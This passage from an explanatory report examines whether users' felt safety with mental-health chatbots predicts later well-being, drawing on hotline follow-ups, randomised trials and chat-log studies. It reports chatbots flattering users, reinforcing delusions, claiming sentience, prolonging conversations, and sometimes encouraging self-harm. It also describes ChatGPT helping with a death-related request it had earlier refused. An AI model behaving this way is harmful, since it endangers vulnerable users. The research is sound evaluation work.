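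Satisfaction has a weaker record as a guide to outcomes. In the early 1990s the US Army spent about $80 million on a demonstration programme at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, that gave soldiers' children a much wider range of mental health services. Leonard Bickman and colleagues compared it with ordinary services at two other bases. Families at Fort Bragg got help more easily and were more satisfied, but their children's symptoms improved no more than those of children at the other bases. The families had good reason to value easier access, but evaluators who measured only satisfaction would have judged the programme a clinical success.

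### People who can't be reached

An evaluator who measures harm directly has to find people again after the conversation. *Hotline Evaluation and Linkage Project Category II* (Kalafat, Gould and Munfakh, 2005) reports that suicidal thoughts returned for 43.2% of the 380 suicidal callers who gave a follow-up interview, or about 164 people. No one knows whether they returned for the other 705 of the 1,085 callers in the study.

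If none of those 705 had suicidal thoughts again, the true share was 164 of 1,085, or 15%. If all of them did, it was 869 of 1,085, or 80%. In general, if researchers reach a share *r* of a group and a share *p* of those reached have the outcome, the true share is between *rp* and *rp* + (1 − *r*). The gap between these limits is the share of people not reached, so interviewing more callers doesn't narrow it unless the response rate rises.

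Neither extreme is likely. The callers who gave interviews had been at lower risk than those who did not, which suggests that the true figure was above 43.2%. If 60% of the missing callers had suicidal thoughts again, the overall share would be 54%. Even the upper limit of 80% leaves out some of the people in most danger, because counsellors often skipped the assessment when a caller was at high risk.

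The Beijing hotline did much better. Its staff planned six follow-up calls over a year, tried three times on the same day if nobody answered, and asked relatives whether a caller they could not reach had died. They reached 1,656 of 2,000 callers at least once, and 278 of them (16.8%) had a suicidal act, including seven who died. If none of the 344 missing callers had one, the share of all 2,000 callers would be 13.9%.

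The 16.8% is probably too low, because the missing callers were more likely to have reported high suicidal intent and many of the callers whom staff did reach soon dropped out. The 1,656 callers contributed 8,045 months of follow-up, an average of less than five months each. Of the callers who attempted suicide, 60% first did so within a month of the call, so following up early reaches many of the people who most need help. But that share may be high partly because the hotline lost touch with callers who made an attempt later.

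Missing survey responses can also reverse a comparison between two services. Suppose everyone who used version A answers the follow-up survey, but half of the people who came to harm after using version B have deleted the app and don't reply. Researchers would count 42 harmed users among the 958 who replied, or 4.4%, and version B would look much safer than A.

### How many people a trial needs

Harm is also rarer than a change in feelings, so a trial must include many more people to detect a difference in it. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one of a given size. With those standards, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

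*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of people with the outcome in the two groups. The formula squares the difference between them, so halving that difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed. The table applies the formula to the invented chatbots and to a 25% relative fall in each of the real outcomes.

| Outcome | Rates compared | People needed in each group |
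|---|---|---|
| Feeling safe, versions A and B | 50% and 80% | 36 |
| Harm, versions A and B | 7% and 8.4% | 5,700 |
| Suicidal thoughts within about three weeks, at the rate in Kalafat and colleagues | 43.2% and 32.4% | 310 |
| Suicidal act within a year, at the rate in Wu and colleagues | 16.8% and 12.6% | 1,110 |
| Suicide, at the rate among older men using the Hong Kong helpline | 86.3 and 64.7 per 100,000 | 254,000 |

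A company could therefore learn in an afternoon, with 72 users, that version B feels safer, but it would need more than 11,000 users and a month of follow-up to learn that version B does more harm. This difference is probably a major reason so many evaluations stop at the end of the conversation.

The last row uses an unusually high suicide rate. At the rate among older women who used the same helpline, 42.8 per 100,000, each group would need about 513,000 people. Crisis lines would also have to identify people to follow them up or check their records, and Hoffberg and colleagues note that this conflicts with a long tradition of anonymity. A chatbot company with hundreds of millions of registered users could assemble groups this large, but it would still need users' consent and a lawful way to match them with death records.

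Much smaller organisations could measure other outcomes. A trial with 310 people in each group could detect a 25% fall in the return of suicidal thoughts if everyone responded. If only 35% responded, the researchers would need to enrol almost 900 people in each group, and they still wouldn't know how those who didn't respond were doing.

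## Chatbot trials that measured both ratings and later well-being

Since late 2025, several teams have published experiments that can test whether users' feelings about a chatbot predict their later well-being. The researchers randomly assigned people to different chatbots, asked them to rate the conversations, and measured their well-being again weeks later. The ratings covered whether people liked the chatbot, felt understood by it or were comfortable telling it personal things, none of which exactly matches this report's definition of felt safety. The three largest trials used paid volunteers from the general population.

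### Turning a chatbot's warmth up and down

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two trials with a total of 3,534 British adults. The trials varied how much a chatbot sought a relationship with its user. A relationship-seeking chatbot joked, simulated emotion, claimed to have life experiences and expressed interest in the user's life.

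Telling a chatbot to be warm gives only rough control, and a user can undo it by asking for a different style. The researchers instead changed the numbers inside the model, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, while it was writing. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. Using thousands of pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one not, the researchers trained a fixed list of numbers, *v*. Adding *v* to the activations at one middle layer made the relationship-seeking reply more likely, and subtracting it made the other reply more likely. During the trials, the model therefore used

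*h*′ = *h* + *λv*

where *h* stands for the original activations and *λ* for the dose. The five doses were −1 (cold and formal), −0.5, 0 (the unaltered model), 0.5 and 1 (the warmest). In a preliminary study, 297 people found the chatbot steadily more relationship-seeking as the dose rose, with little loss of coherence. However, the model also became more sycophantic at higher doses, so the trials can't separate the effects of warmth from those of flattery.

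In the main trial, 2,028 people talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned the dose, the topic (personal and emotional matters or UK policy) and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. In the second trial, 1,506 people had a single session and, about a month later, answered questions again.

After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100. In the first session, they found the relationship-seeking versions (doses above 0) 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones (doses below 0). By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because people tired of the relationship-seeking versions and came to like the relationship-avoiding ones more than they had at first. Ratings were highest at a dose of 0.5 and lower at 1. The researchers estimated that the typical model released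 in 2025 behaved like a dose of about 0.3.

Participants reported each week how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished. This measure of attachment rose over the month, especially with the relationship-seeking versions, even as participants felt less understood. About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as an early sign of dependency. Relationship-seeking versions led to roughly one additional case of this pattern for every 23 users.

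Before and after the month, participants also completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, general well-being, loneliness and social contact. The researchers combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health. Relationship-seeking versions made no difference to emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and no clear difference to social health (0.04, −0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but very small average effects, so the trial is fairly strong evidence that four weeks of extra warmth neither helped nor harmed the average volunteer. Giving the chatbot memory of earlier conversations made no difference either.

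The topic did have a small effect on emotional health:

| Measure | Relationship-seeking compared with relationship-avoiding | Emotional topics compared with political ones |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging (0–100) | 7.4 higher | No clear difference |
| Likeable (0–100) | 5.4 higher | 2.1 higher |
| Felt understood (0–100) | 10.3 higher | 3.5 higher |
| Comfortable sharing personal thoughts (0–100) | 2.5 higher | 6.7 higher |
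| Helpful (0–100) | No clear difference | 4.3 lower |
| Emotional health after four weeks | No difference | 0.06 standard deviations lower |

The question about sharing personal thoughts comes closest to measuring felt safety. People who discussed emotional topics were more comfortable confiding in the chatbot, but their emotional health was slightly worse at the end. Some of the difference in comfort probably comes from the topic, since a debate about policy gives people little reason to confide anything. The difference in health is so small that if we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had discussed emotions would be the healthier about 48 times in 100.

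Helpfulness ratings matched outcomes more closely. In one comparison, neither ratings nor outcomes differed between groups, and in the other, the group with worse outcomes also gave lower ratings. Two comparisons can't establish a rule, and researchers learned very little about crisis-line callers from helpfulness ratings. But the result is a reason to ask users about several feelings separately instead of combining them into one score.

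Emotional conversations may not have harmed anyone. People who discussed politics for a month ended with better emotional health than those who had only a single session (by 0.09 standard deviations), while people who discussed emotions for a month ended about the same as the single-session group. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations took up time people could have spent on something more useful. The comparison with single-session participants is weaker than the others because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other. The confidence interval for the political group, 0.08 to 0.25, is also not centred on 0.09, so one of these numbers is probably a misprint.

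### Feeling understood by a chatbot that agrees

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, varied how readily a chatbot agreed with its users while keeping its tone the same. Over three weeks, 1,364 American adults either had twelve conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, or used no chatbot for the study. The researchers chose topics where agreeing with the user could be harmful, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship.

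Users of the sycophantic version felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterward than users of the neutral version. They also felt increasingly understood over the weeks, even though the chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations.

Although they rated their chatbot more highly, they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, scoring them 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral version. They did not spend less time with other people or feel less understood by them, and emotional well-being did not differ between the three chatbots.

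That one outcome should be read with some caution. The difference is 0.2 standard deviations, so a random user of the neutral version would be more satisfied than a random user of the sycophantic version about 56 times in 100. The researchers had planned to measure social satisfaction but classed it as exploratory, not one of their main tests. The comparison is also with a neutral chatbot, so it doesn't show that sycophantic chatbots leave people less satisfied than using no chatbot.

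Ibrahim and colleagues think that the chatbot raised the standard by which users judged other people. Users of the neutral version felt 0.56 points better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, but the gap was 0.13 for users of the sycophantic version. A statistical analysis linked this smaller gap to lower satisfaction, but the researchers could not assign people a smaller gap, so something else may explain the link.

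A shorter experiment with 592 people may matter more for someone like Petra, who has told nobody else about her thoughts. After a single conversation with the sycophantic version, people were more likely to feel they had talked about their problem enough. They also expected a friend, partner or relative to need more effort to understand them. A user who feels finished with a subject has less reason to raise it with anyone else. However, both effects were small, and the researchers did not check whether people later talked to someone close to them about the problem.

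In another experiment, 500 people tried all three versions and chose the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice. A company that let users vote would therefore have picked the version with the weakest evidence of a later benefit.

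Three weeks may be too short to detect changes in how much time people spend with others. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a study that followed chatbot users over time, links sustained AI companionship to less contact with other people and, through that, to lower well-being. Nobody assigned these users to have an AI companion, so people who were already withdrawing from others may have been more likely to keep one.

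### Following a chatbot's advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 2,302 British adults had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. About 95% answered questions again two to three weeks later.

By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Even among people who called their problem very severe, 62% had done so. In the hobby group, 59.5% had followed some of its advice.

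Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem had slightly lower well-being than those who had discussed hobbies, by 0.09 points on a combined score in which one point is roughly a standard deviation. At the follow-up, the difference was 0.02 and could easily have been due to chance. The follow-up results support neither the harm suggested by well-being right after the chat nor the large benefit suggested by the number of people who took the advice.

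The researchers also asked whether the advice had made people feel better. The two groups gave similar answers and had similar later well-being, so perceived effectiveness was consistent with the measured outcome. But in both groups, people who had followed the advice rated its benefit about one point higher on a five-point scale, and their well-being had improved more than that of people who had not. Following a tip about a hobby was associated with at least as large an improvement as following advice about a serious problem. People who are ready to make changes may both follow advice and feel better, whatever the advice is.

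Between 6% and 8% of people in each condition went from mild symptoms of depression or anxiety to a level that suggests a clinical problem, or worsened by a similar amount. Without a control group, the chatbot could have appeared to cause these declines. But they were about as common in the hobby group, so the trial provides no evidence that discussing problems caused them.

Personalisation had a small benefit. When the chatbot had details about the person, more people followed its advice, and well-being at the follow-up was 0.05 points higher than with a chatbot without them, though no better than in the hobby group. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a five-day Google DeepMind trial with 992 people, found that changes in how close people felt to a chatbot and how useful they thought it was depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. Ratings from a first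 and a fifth conversation are therefore not directly comparable, even if the chatbot hasn't changed.

### Trials in which users did better

Some trials have found that people given a chatbot do better than people without one. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges to the Flourish app or a waiting list for six weeks. The app's chatbot, Sunnie, asks how the user is feeling and suggests activities such as keeping a journal, complimenting someone or taking a walk.

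The researchers asked students afterwards what using the app had been like, but did not collect numerical ratings of the conversations. Unprompted, 58% of the students said their general well-being had improved. The questionnaire results partly supported this. By the sixth week, students with the app reported more positive feelings than those on the waiting list (0.33 standard deviations), and over the six weeks they also did slightly better on loneliness, belonging and resilience. Depression, anxiety, stress and negative feelings did not change detectably.

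The students' comments therefore matched their scores on feeling good, but the scores showed no reduction in distress. Even the evidence for the gains is somewhat weak. The researchers tested about a dozen main outcomes for differences in how the groups changed over time, and the smallest p-value was 0.020. If the app had no effect, a dozen independent tests would still have a 46% chance of producing at least one result below 0.05. None of the results would survive the strictest correction for multiple testing. Still, about seven results pointed the same way, which is more than chance alone would usually produce, even allowing for overlap between the measures.

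The strongest results for a generative chatbot come from Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College trained on model conversations between therapists and patients. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau) reports a 2025 trial with 210 adults who had significant symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Half used Therabot for four weeks, with daily reminders, and could keep using it for another four. The others were on a waiting list.

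Users were fairly satisfied (5.3 out of 7), and they rated their working alliance with Therabot about as highly as patients usually rate theirs with a human therapist. Their symptoms also improved more than those of people on the waiting list:

| Average fall in depression score (out of 27) | Therabot | Waiting list |
|---|---|---|
| After four weeks | 6.1 | 2.6 |
| After eight weeks | 7.9 | 4.2 |

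These figures come from *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a summary on National Elf Service, a British website that reviews mental health research. According to the summary, a fall of five points is usually enough to matter to a patient. The average Therabot user improved by more than that, but people on the waiting list improved 43% as much in the first four weeks. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) gives an average reduction in depressive symptoms of 51%, but part of that would probably have happened without the chatbot. A fairer estimate of Therabot's effect is the difference between the groups, about 3.5 points.

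Good ratings and good outcomes occurred together in this trial, but only one group had a chatbot to rate, so the results can't show whether users would have recovered faster with a version they liked more.

Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigned 147 adults to a therapy chatbot called ChatMind, to ordinary ChatGPT or to no chatbot for three weeks. On one of two depression scales, both chatbot groups improved more than the group without a chatbot, and by about the same amount. The other depression scale and the measures of anxiety and well-being showed no clear differences. Participants did not rate the conversations, but they may have preferred ChatGPT, since 38 of 60 people completed all their sessions with it, compared with 17 of 44 with ChatMind. If so, the preference made no visible difference to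 their depression.

### Whether the people who felt safest improved most

A study by employees of Spring Health, an American mental health company, measured felt safety more directly than any of these trials. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues (2026) gave the company's prototype to 125 adults with at least mild depression or anxiety. After their first session, participants rated how emotionally safe they felt, how comfortable they were sharing things, and whether they trusted the chatbot and felt understood by it. The researchers measured participants' symptoms again two weeks later.

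People who had felt emotionally safe did not improve detectably more than the others. Trust, comfort and feeling heard did not predict improvement either. Improvement correlated weakly with three other first impressions: that the chatbot understood the person's concerns (0.22), that it was professional (0.25) and that its replies were personal to them (0.29). At the one-week survey, however, people who felt safer reported a stronger alliance with the chatbot and found it more acceptable.

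With just over a hundred people at the follow-up, the study could easily miss a real correlation of 0.15 and is too small to show that feeling understood matters more than feeling safe. It had no control group, the company changed the prototype between batches of participants, and people could earn up to $275 for taking part. A company could not use even a clear correlation to choose between two versions of a chatbot.

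ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports a more favourable result among distressed university students. Those who used an AI platform for twelve weeks were less anxious at the end than those in face-to-face group therapy. Students who felt a stronger alliance with the AI used it more, and the alliance was indirectly linked to improvement in symptoms. This fits the idea that a good relationship helps by keeping people engaged. But improvement may also have strengthened the alliance, as it may with human therapists.

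Ratings can also miss a real difference in quality. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of Woebot, a self-help chatbot, among 160 adults for two weeks. Users confirmed the generative version's summaries of their problems 98% of the time, compared with 69% for a version that followed fixed rules. Yet the two groups were about equally satisfied and reported the same bond with the chatbot. The trial did not report symptoms, so it is unknown whether the more accurate summaries helped users.

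### Comparison groups and funding

Much of the apparent conflict in the trials' findings on whether chatbots help disappears when we sort the trials by what the comparison group received.

| Trial | What the other group had | Difference in the later outcome, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Heinz and colleagues | Waiting list | Anxiety 0.79 lower after eight weeks |
| Kuta and colleagues | No chatbot | Depression 0.44 to 0.47 lower on one of two scales |
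| Cachia and colleagues | Waiting list | Positive feelings 0.33 higher, symptoms unchanged |
| Luettgau and colleagues | A chat about hobbies | No clear difference in well-being |
| Kuta and colleagues | ChatGPT instead of ChatMind | No clear difference in depression |
| Kirk and colleagues | A colder version | No difference in emotional health |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | A neutral version | Social satisfaction 0.20 lower, emotional well-being unchanged |

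The benefits appear when the comparison group had no chatbot, and mostly disappear when it had a different conversation. Having a chatbot to talk to may help somewhat, with its style making little difference. But expectation could also account for some of the benefit, because all these outcomes are self-reported and participants in the first three trials knew which group they were in. People given a new app expect to feel better, while people on a waiting list know they are missing out. The trial of ChatMind can't separate the two explanations, because people in both of its chatbot groups had reason to expect improvement.

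Pooled results are weaker than Therabot's. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, a meta-analysis published in November 2026, found a moderate average benefit for depression (0.40 standard deviations) and almost none for anxiety (0.03). Another meta-analysis, *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, found a similar benefit for depression in young people (0.43), but its estimate for generative chatbots alone was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect.

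Funding and affiliations follow the same division. Two of the Flourish trial's researchers work for the company that makes the app and sit on its board, and a third advises it and owns shares. Dartmouth funded the trial of its own chatbot. Most of the researchers on Kirk's and Luettgau's trials work at universities or at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, although two of Luettgau's co-authors have ties to Limbic, which makes AI for mental health care. The institute also helped fund Ibrahim's work.

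A developer has a motive to compare its product with no intervention, because that is the easiest test to pass. That motive is a better reason for caution than suspicion about the data, since the Flourish team registered its plan in advance and reported that symptoms had not changed, a result the company presumably did not want. Government researchers looking for risks have leanings too, and may be more inclined to test whether a chatbot's warmth harms users than whether it helps them.

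### How far the results apply to people in crisis

These effect sizes should not be applied to people in crisis. Kirk, Ibrahim, Luettgau and their colleagues studied ordinary adults who were mostly not in danger, and Kirk and Luettgau warn that their results may not hold for vulnerable users. A volunteer paid to discuss a career problem at a set time differs from Petra at 1:40 a.m. in almost everything that could affect the outcome.

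Someone with nobody else to talk to might benefit much more from a warm reply than the average volunteer did. In the Spring Health study, people with worse symptoms at the start improved more, but the study had no control group, so we can't tell whether they would have improved anyway. But someone who is thinking about suicide could also be harmed much more than the average volunteer if a chatbot agrees with something it shouldn't.

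Averages from general samples also reveal little about rare, serious harm. If none of *n* people is seriously harmed, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. About 800 people used the relationship-seeking versions in Kirk's main trial, so even if none had been seriously harmed, the true rate could have been as high as about 1 in 270. The people most likely to be harmed may also be missing from such a sample, and a four-week average for loneliness doesn't measure what happens in the hours after a crisis.

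The trials show that developers can make people like a chatbot more, feel more understood and become more attached to it without improving their well-being a few weeks later. It is therefore unreasonable to assume, without evidence, that better ratings from people in crisis mean fewer of them come to harm. The models in these trials are now old, and newer ones may behave differently, but that would need its own evidence.

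Researchers often exclude people at risk of suicide to protect them. The Spring Health study excluded anyone who had had suicidal thoughts in the previous two weeks, so Petra could not have taken part. The Woebot trial excluded people with a suicidal plan, suicidal intent or a recent attempt. Petra has suicidal thoughts but no plan, so she could have joined that trial, but its results would not have shown whether her thoughts came back.

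Therabot's trial is the closest to a crisis setting, but it tested a chatbot under human supervision. Staff read Therabot's replies after they were sent and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as one that gave medical advice. According to Dartmouth, the researchers warned that without oversight by clinicians, such systems can become dangerous to someone in a crisis.

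No published randomised trial seems to have assigned suicidal people to different generative chatbots and then followed their suicidal thoughts. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) took a step towards such research by having clinicians respond when a mental health chatbot detected suicide risk. It studied how to implement this arrangement, so it can't show whether users came to less harm than they would have with another chatbot or none.

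## How a conversation can feel safe while risk rises

Without trials of people in crisis, researchers have had to rely on chat logs, diaries, online posts and news reports. These suggest four ways a conversation that feels safe could leave someone worse off. The chatbot might affirm a harmful belief or plan, or give reassurance that keeps an anxiety going. The user might confide only in the chatbot, or gradually stop turning to people for help. All four are plausible, but researchers have not yet shown that any of them makes serious harm more common.

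### Affirming a harmful belief or plan

Suppose Petra writes that her family would be relieved if she stopped calling. If the chatbot agrees, or comforts her as though this were true, she feels understood, becomes more certain, and explains the belief in more detail. The chatbot bases its next reply on the whole conversation, including its own earlier agreement, so it becomes less likely to question the belief, and after an hour she stops calling home.

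The sycophancy experiments showed that agreement makes people feel understood, but their participants were ordinary volunteers. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Many of the 19 came from a support group, and journalists referred others. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o.

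The researchers, most of them at Stanford University, read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do, such as expressing suicidal thoughts or claiming to be sentient. Google's Gemini 3 Flash read every message together with the three before it and scored how well each code fitted, from 0 to 10. A score of 7 usually counted as a match, but most codes about harm required a 9. When the researchers coded 560 messages themselves, Gemini's coding matched their majority view 77.9% of the time.

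Two researchers also read all 81 messages that Gemini had flagged as suicidal and confirmed 69. They did not search the unflagged messages in the same way, so the true number is probably higher.

| What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|
| User messages that showed delusional thinking | 15.5% |
| Chatbot messages that presented the chatbot as sentient | 21.2% |
| Chatbot messages that ascribed grand significance to the user or their ideas | 37.5% |
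| Suicidal messages after which the chatbot acknowledged the user's feelings | 66.2% |
| Suicidal messages after which it discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help | 56.4% |
| Suicidal messages after which it encouraged or facilitated self-harm | 9.9% |

The chatbots acknowledged suicidal users' feelings more often than they steered those users away from harm, so some users may have felt heard without being directed towards help. The 9.9% figure is alarming, although it represents only about seven messages. The paper also gives conflicting figures for sycophantic replies, putting them at more than 70% of chatbot messages in one place and more than 80% in another.

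These percentages do not show how often chatbot users come to harm. The researchers recruited people because they had come to harm, and left out logs without signs of delusion. Studying 19 members of a support group for injured drivers would not show how often driving injures people. Having many messages doesn't solve this, because messages from the same person are not independent. The researchers also had no diagnoses or health records.

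Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the logs of 19 people from the same project to ask whether the chatbots had influenced the users or only echoed them. They labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion. In their model, a delusional message makes later ones more likely, and its influence after *t* turns is

*β*e^(−*λt*)

where *β* is its strength and *λ* is how quickly it fades. The influence of successive messages adds up.

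| Influence | Strength (*β*) | Turns until it halves | Average across the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Users had a strong effect on the chatbot, but that effect faded almost immediately. The chatbot's influence on itself was the largest on average, so once it had gone along with a delusion, it tended to keep doing so. The strengths and averages are in log-odds, so 1.09 means roughly three times the odds of another delusional message. When the researchers removed the chatbot's influence on the user from their statistical model, it fitted the logs significantly worse.

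This shows that chatbot messages helped predict what users wrote next, but not that they caused it. A run of sleepless nights could have made a user's delusions grow regardless of what the chatbot wrote. The language model that labeled the messages also missed about a fifth of the user messages that human raters considered delusional. If it missed a user's delusional message but labeled the chatbot's reply as delusional, the chatbot would wrongly appear to have started the delusional exchange.

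The biggest gap is the missing comparison with a chatbot that disagreed. Mehta and colleagues point out that contradicting a delusion often doesn't work, and that radio and television shaped the content of people's delusions without necessarily causing them.

### Reassurance that keeps an anxiety going

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) have intrusive thoughts, such as a fear of having hurt someone, and feel driven to do something that relieves the distress. Asking a chatbot whether they did anything wrong can bring that relief. But as with other safety behaviours, the relief also keeps the fear going, so they ask again. A chatbot will keep answering after a friend might have tired of the question.

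For *Reassurance Robots*, Barkhuff (2026) read 100 posts about AI on a Reddit forum for people with OCD. In 31, people described compulsions involving AI, such as seeking reassurance, confessing or getting it to make decisions. One poster had felt more anxious since starting to ask ChatGPT for reassurance. Another now took their worries to ChatGPT instead of to friends, and suspected that the friends took this as a sign of improvement. But some posters liked using AI this way, and one wrote that its reassurance always ended a spiral.

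Barkhuff coded the posts alone and did not measure anyone's symptoms. People who are struggling to stop have more reason to post than people who are coping. Some posters would otherwise have asked their parents, whose reassurance can maintain OCD too. Moving the questions to a chatbot might change nothing, or might make things worse because the chatbot is available all night.

Elias Aboujaoude, who works with OCD patients at Stanford, told the journalist Stephanie Hepburn that general-purpose chatbots seemed to be reinforcing some patients' anxiety. Golden and Aboujaoude proposed in 2026 that repeated chatbot use strengthens avoidance, which is common to OCD and anxiety disorders. *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* describes one patient who repeatedly sought reassurance from a chatbot. However, clinicians mostly see people who are unwell, so they can't tell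 how many others seek reassurance from chatbots without being harmed.

*The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* predicts that, if the harm comes from someone else supplying certainty, chatbots should matter less in compulsive hair-pulling and skin-picking, where most of the relief comes from the act itself. Researchers could test this by following people with each condition.

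### Telling only the chatbot

A friend who hears that Petra has thoughts of suicide can ask how she is the next day or go with her to the doctor. If she tells only a chatbot, she may feel less need to tell anyone else. The people around her might think she is doing better, and her doctor can't respond to suicidal thoughts she has never mentioned.

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, died by suicide in February 2025. According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), her therapist had not known she was suicidal, and she had not told her parents or closest friend how bad things were. Months later, that friend found nearly 1,800 pages of her conversations with ChatGPT. Rottenberg had asked it to act as a therapist called Harry and had told it about her suicidal thoughts.

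ChatGPT praised Rottenberg for sharing them and suggested professional help, a safety plan and the 988 crisis line. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log for NPR, thought it had responded to what Rottenberg asked for rather than to her state of mind. It had not explored why she didn't want to tell her therapist. ChatGPT also clearly failed when it helped with a request connected with her death that it had previously refused.

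The television station WKBW reported that Rottenberg instructed ChatGPT not to refer her to professionals and to keep everything private. NPR describes the text she used as a popular prompt from Reddit, so she may not have written those instructions. ChatGPT recommended outside help anyway.

Nobody knows whether Laura Reiley's daughter contacted 988, or whether she would have confided in someone without the chatbot. *She turned to ChatGPT during a mental health crisis* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that Reiley does not believe ChatGPT caused the death. But Reiley thinks that without it, the people around her daughter would have seen more of her distress, and her daughter might still be alive.

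Reiley may be right, but she and Whiteside also saw how ashamed Rottenberg was of being unwell, and people hid suicidal thoughts out of shame long before chatbots. We can't tell from the log which conversations Rottenberg would otherwise have had, but it does show that someone can describe suicidal thoughts in detail and receive a warm reply and a crisis number, while the people who could help know no more than before.

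Larger studies don't establish how often this happens. Most of the young users whom McBain and colleagues surveyed had told nobody that they asked chatbots for advice, but they may have talked to people about the problem. Telling a chatbot could also be practice for telling a person. In the study by Ajmani and colleagues, some users talked to a friend or sought professional care after the chat.

In May 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact, an optional feature that can alert someone the user has chosen. The company gave NPR no data on how many people use it, and there is no evidence yet on whether it helps.

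### Drifting away from human help

People can also lose touch with human help gradually. Someone starts using a chatbot for work, then asks it about an argument, and later tells it things they used to tell a friend. The friend is sometimes busy and has problems too, so calling them begins to seem like more effort than using the chatbot. When a crisis comes, fewer people know the user well enough to notice.

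For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 American adults who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. Eight of them also kept diaries for four weeks, and the study lasted six months. Most participants had started with practical tasks and moved on to personal matters, often without noticing.

Participants valued the chatbot because it was cheap, did not judge them and was always available. The same qualities made it hard to stop using. A therapy session ends after an hour and friends get tired, but a chatbot can continue for as long as the user wants. Its replies often ended with another question, and one participant complained that it got the last word even after being told to stop. Conversations in the diaries lasted from fifteen minutes to four hours.

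One man spent months building a romantic companion in ChatGPT and was distressed when OpenAI changed the model. He also described something like withdrawal when he cut back. A woman said that the chatbot's questions made her "spiral worse", and that talking to a human therapist then resolved the problem.

But these accounts are weaker evidence that chatbots draw people away from human help. The man who described withdrawal had given up therapy because of its cost. Others had lost their insurance, moved away from friends or did not want to burden them. For most participants, the chatbot filled gaps in their support rather than replacing it. Many knew the risks and kept using chatbots because they had few alternatives.

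The study also excluded people in acute distress, and the researchers acknowledge that they already thought such systems were inadequately governed. In the trials by Kirk, Ibrahim and their colleagues, warmer or more agreeable chatbots did not clearly reduce people's contact with others over three or four weeks, though a slower decline remains possible.

In the Stanford logs, conversations continued for more than twice as long on average after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot. Romance may keep people talking, but people who are already inclined to talk for a long time may also be more likely to reach that subject.

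### Other explanations for the reported cases

News reports make chatbot-related harm seem better documented than it is. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) reviewed 71 articles about 36 cases. Suicide was the outcome in 35 of the 61 articles with a clearly coded outcome, but several articles often covered the same person, so these were not 35 separate deaths. The main evidence was usually chat logs or screenshots, and only one article relied mainly on police or medical records. Only four of the 71 articles explicitly mentioned an alternative explanation.

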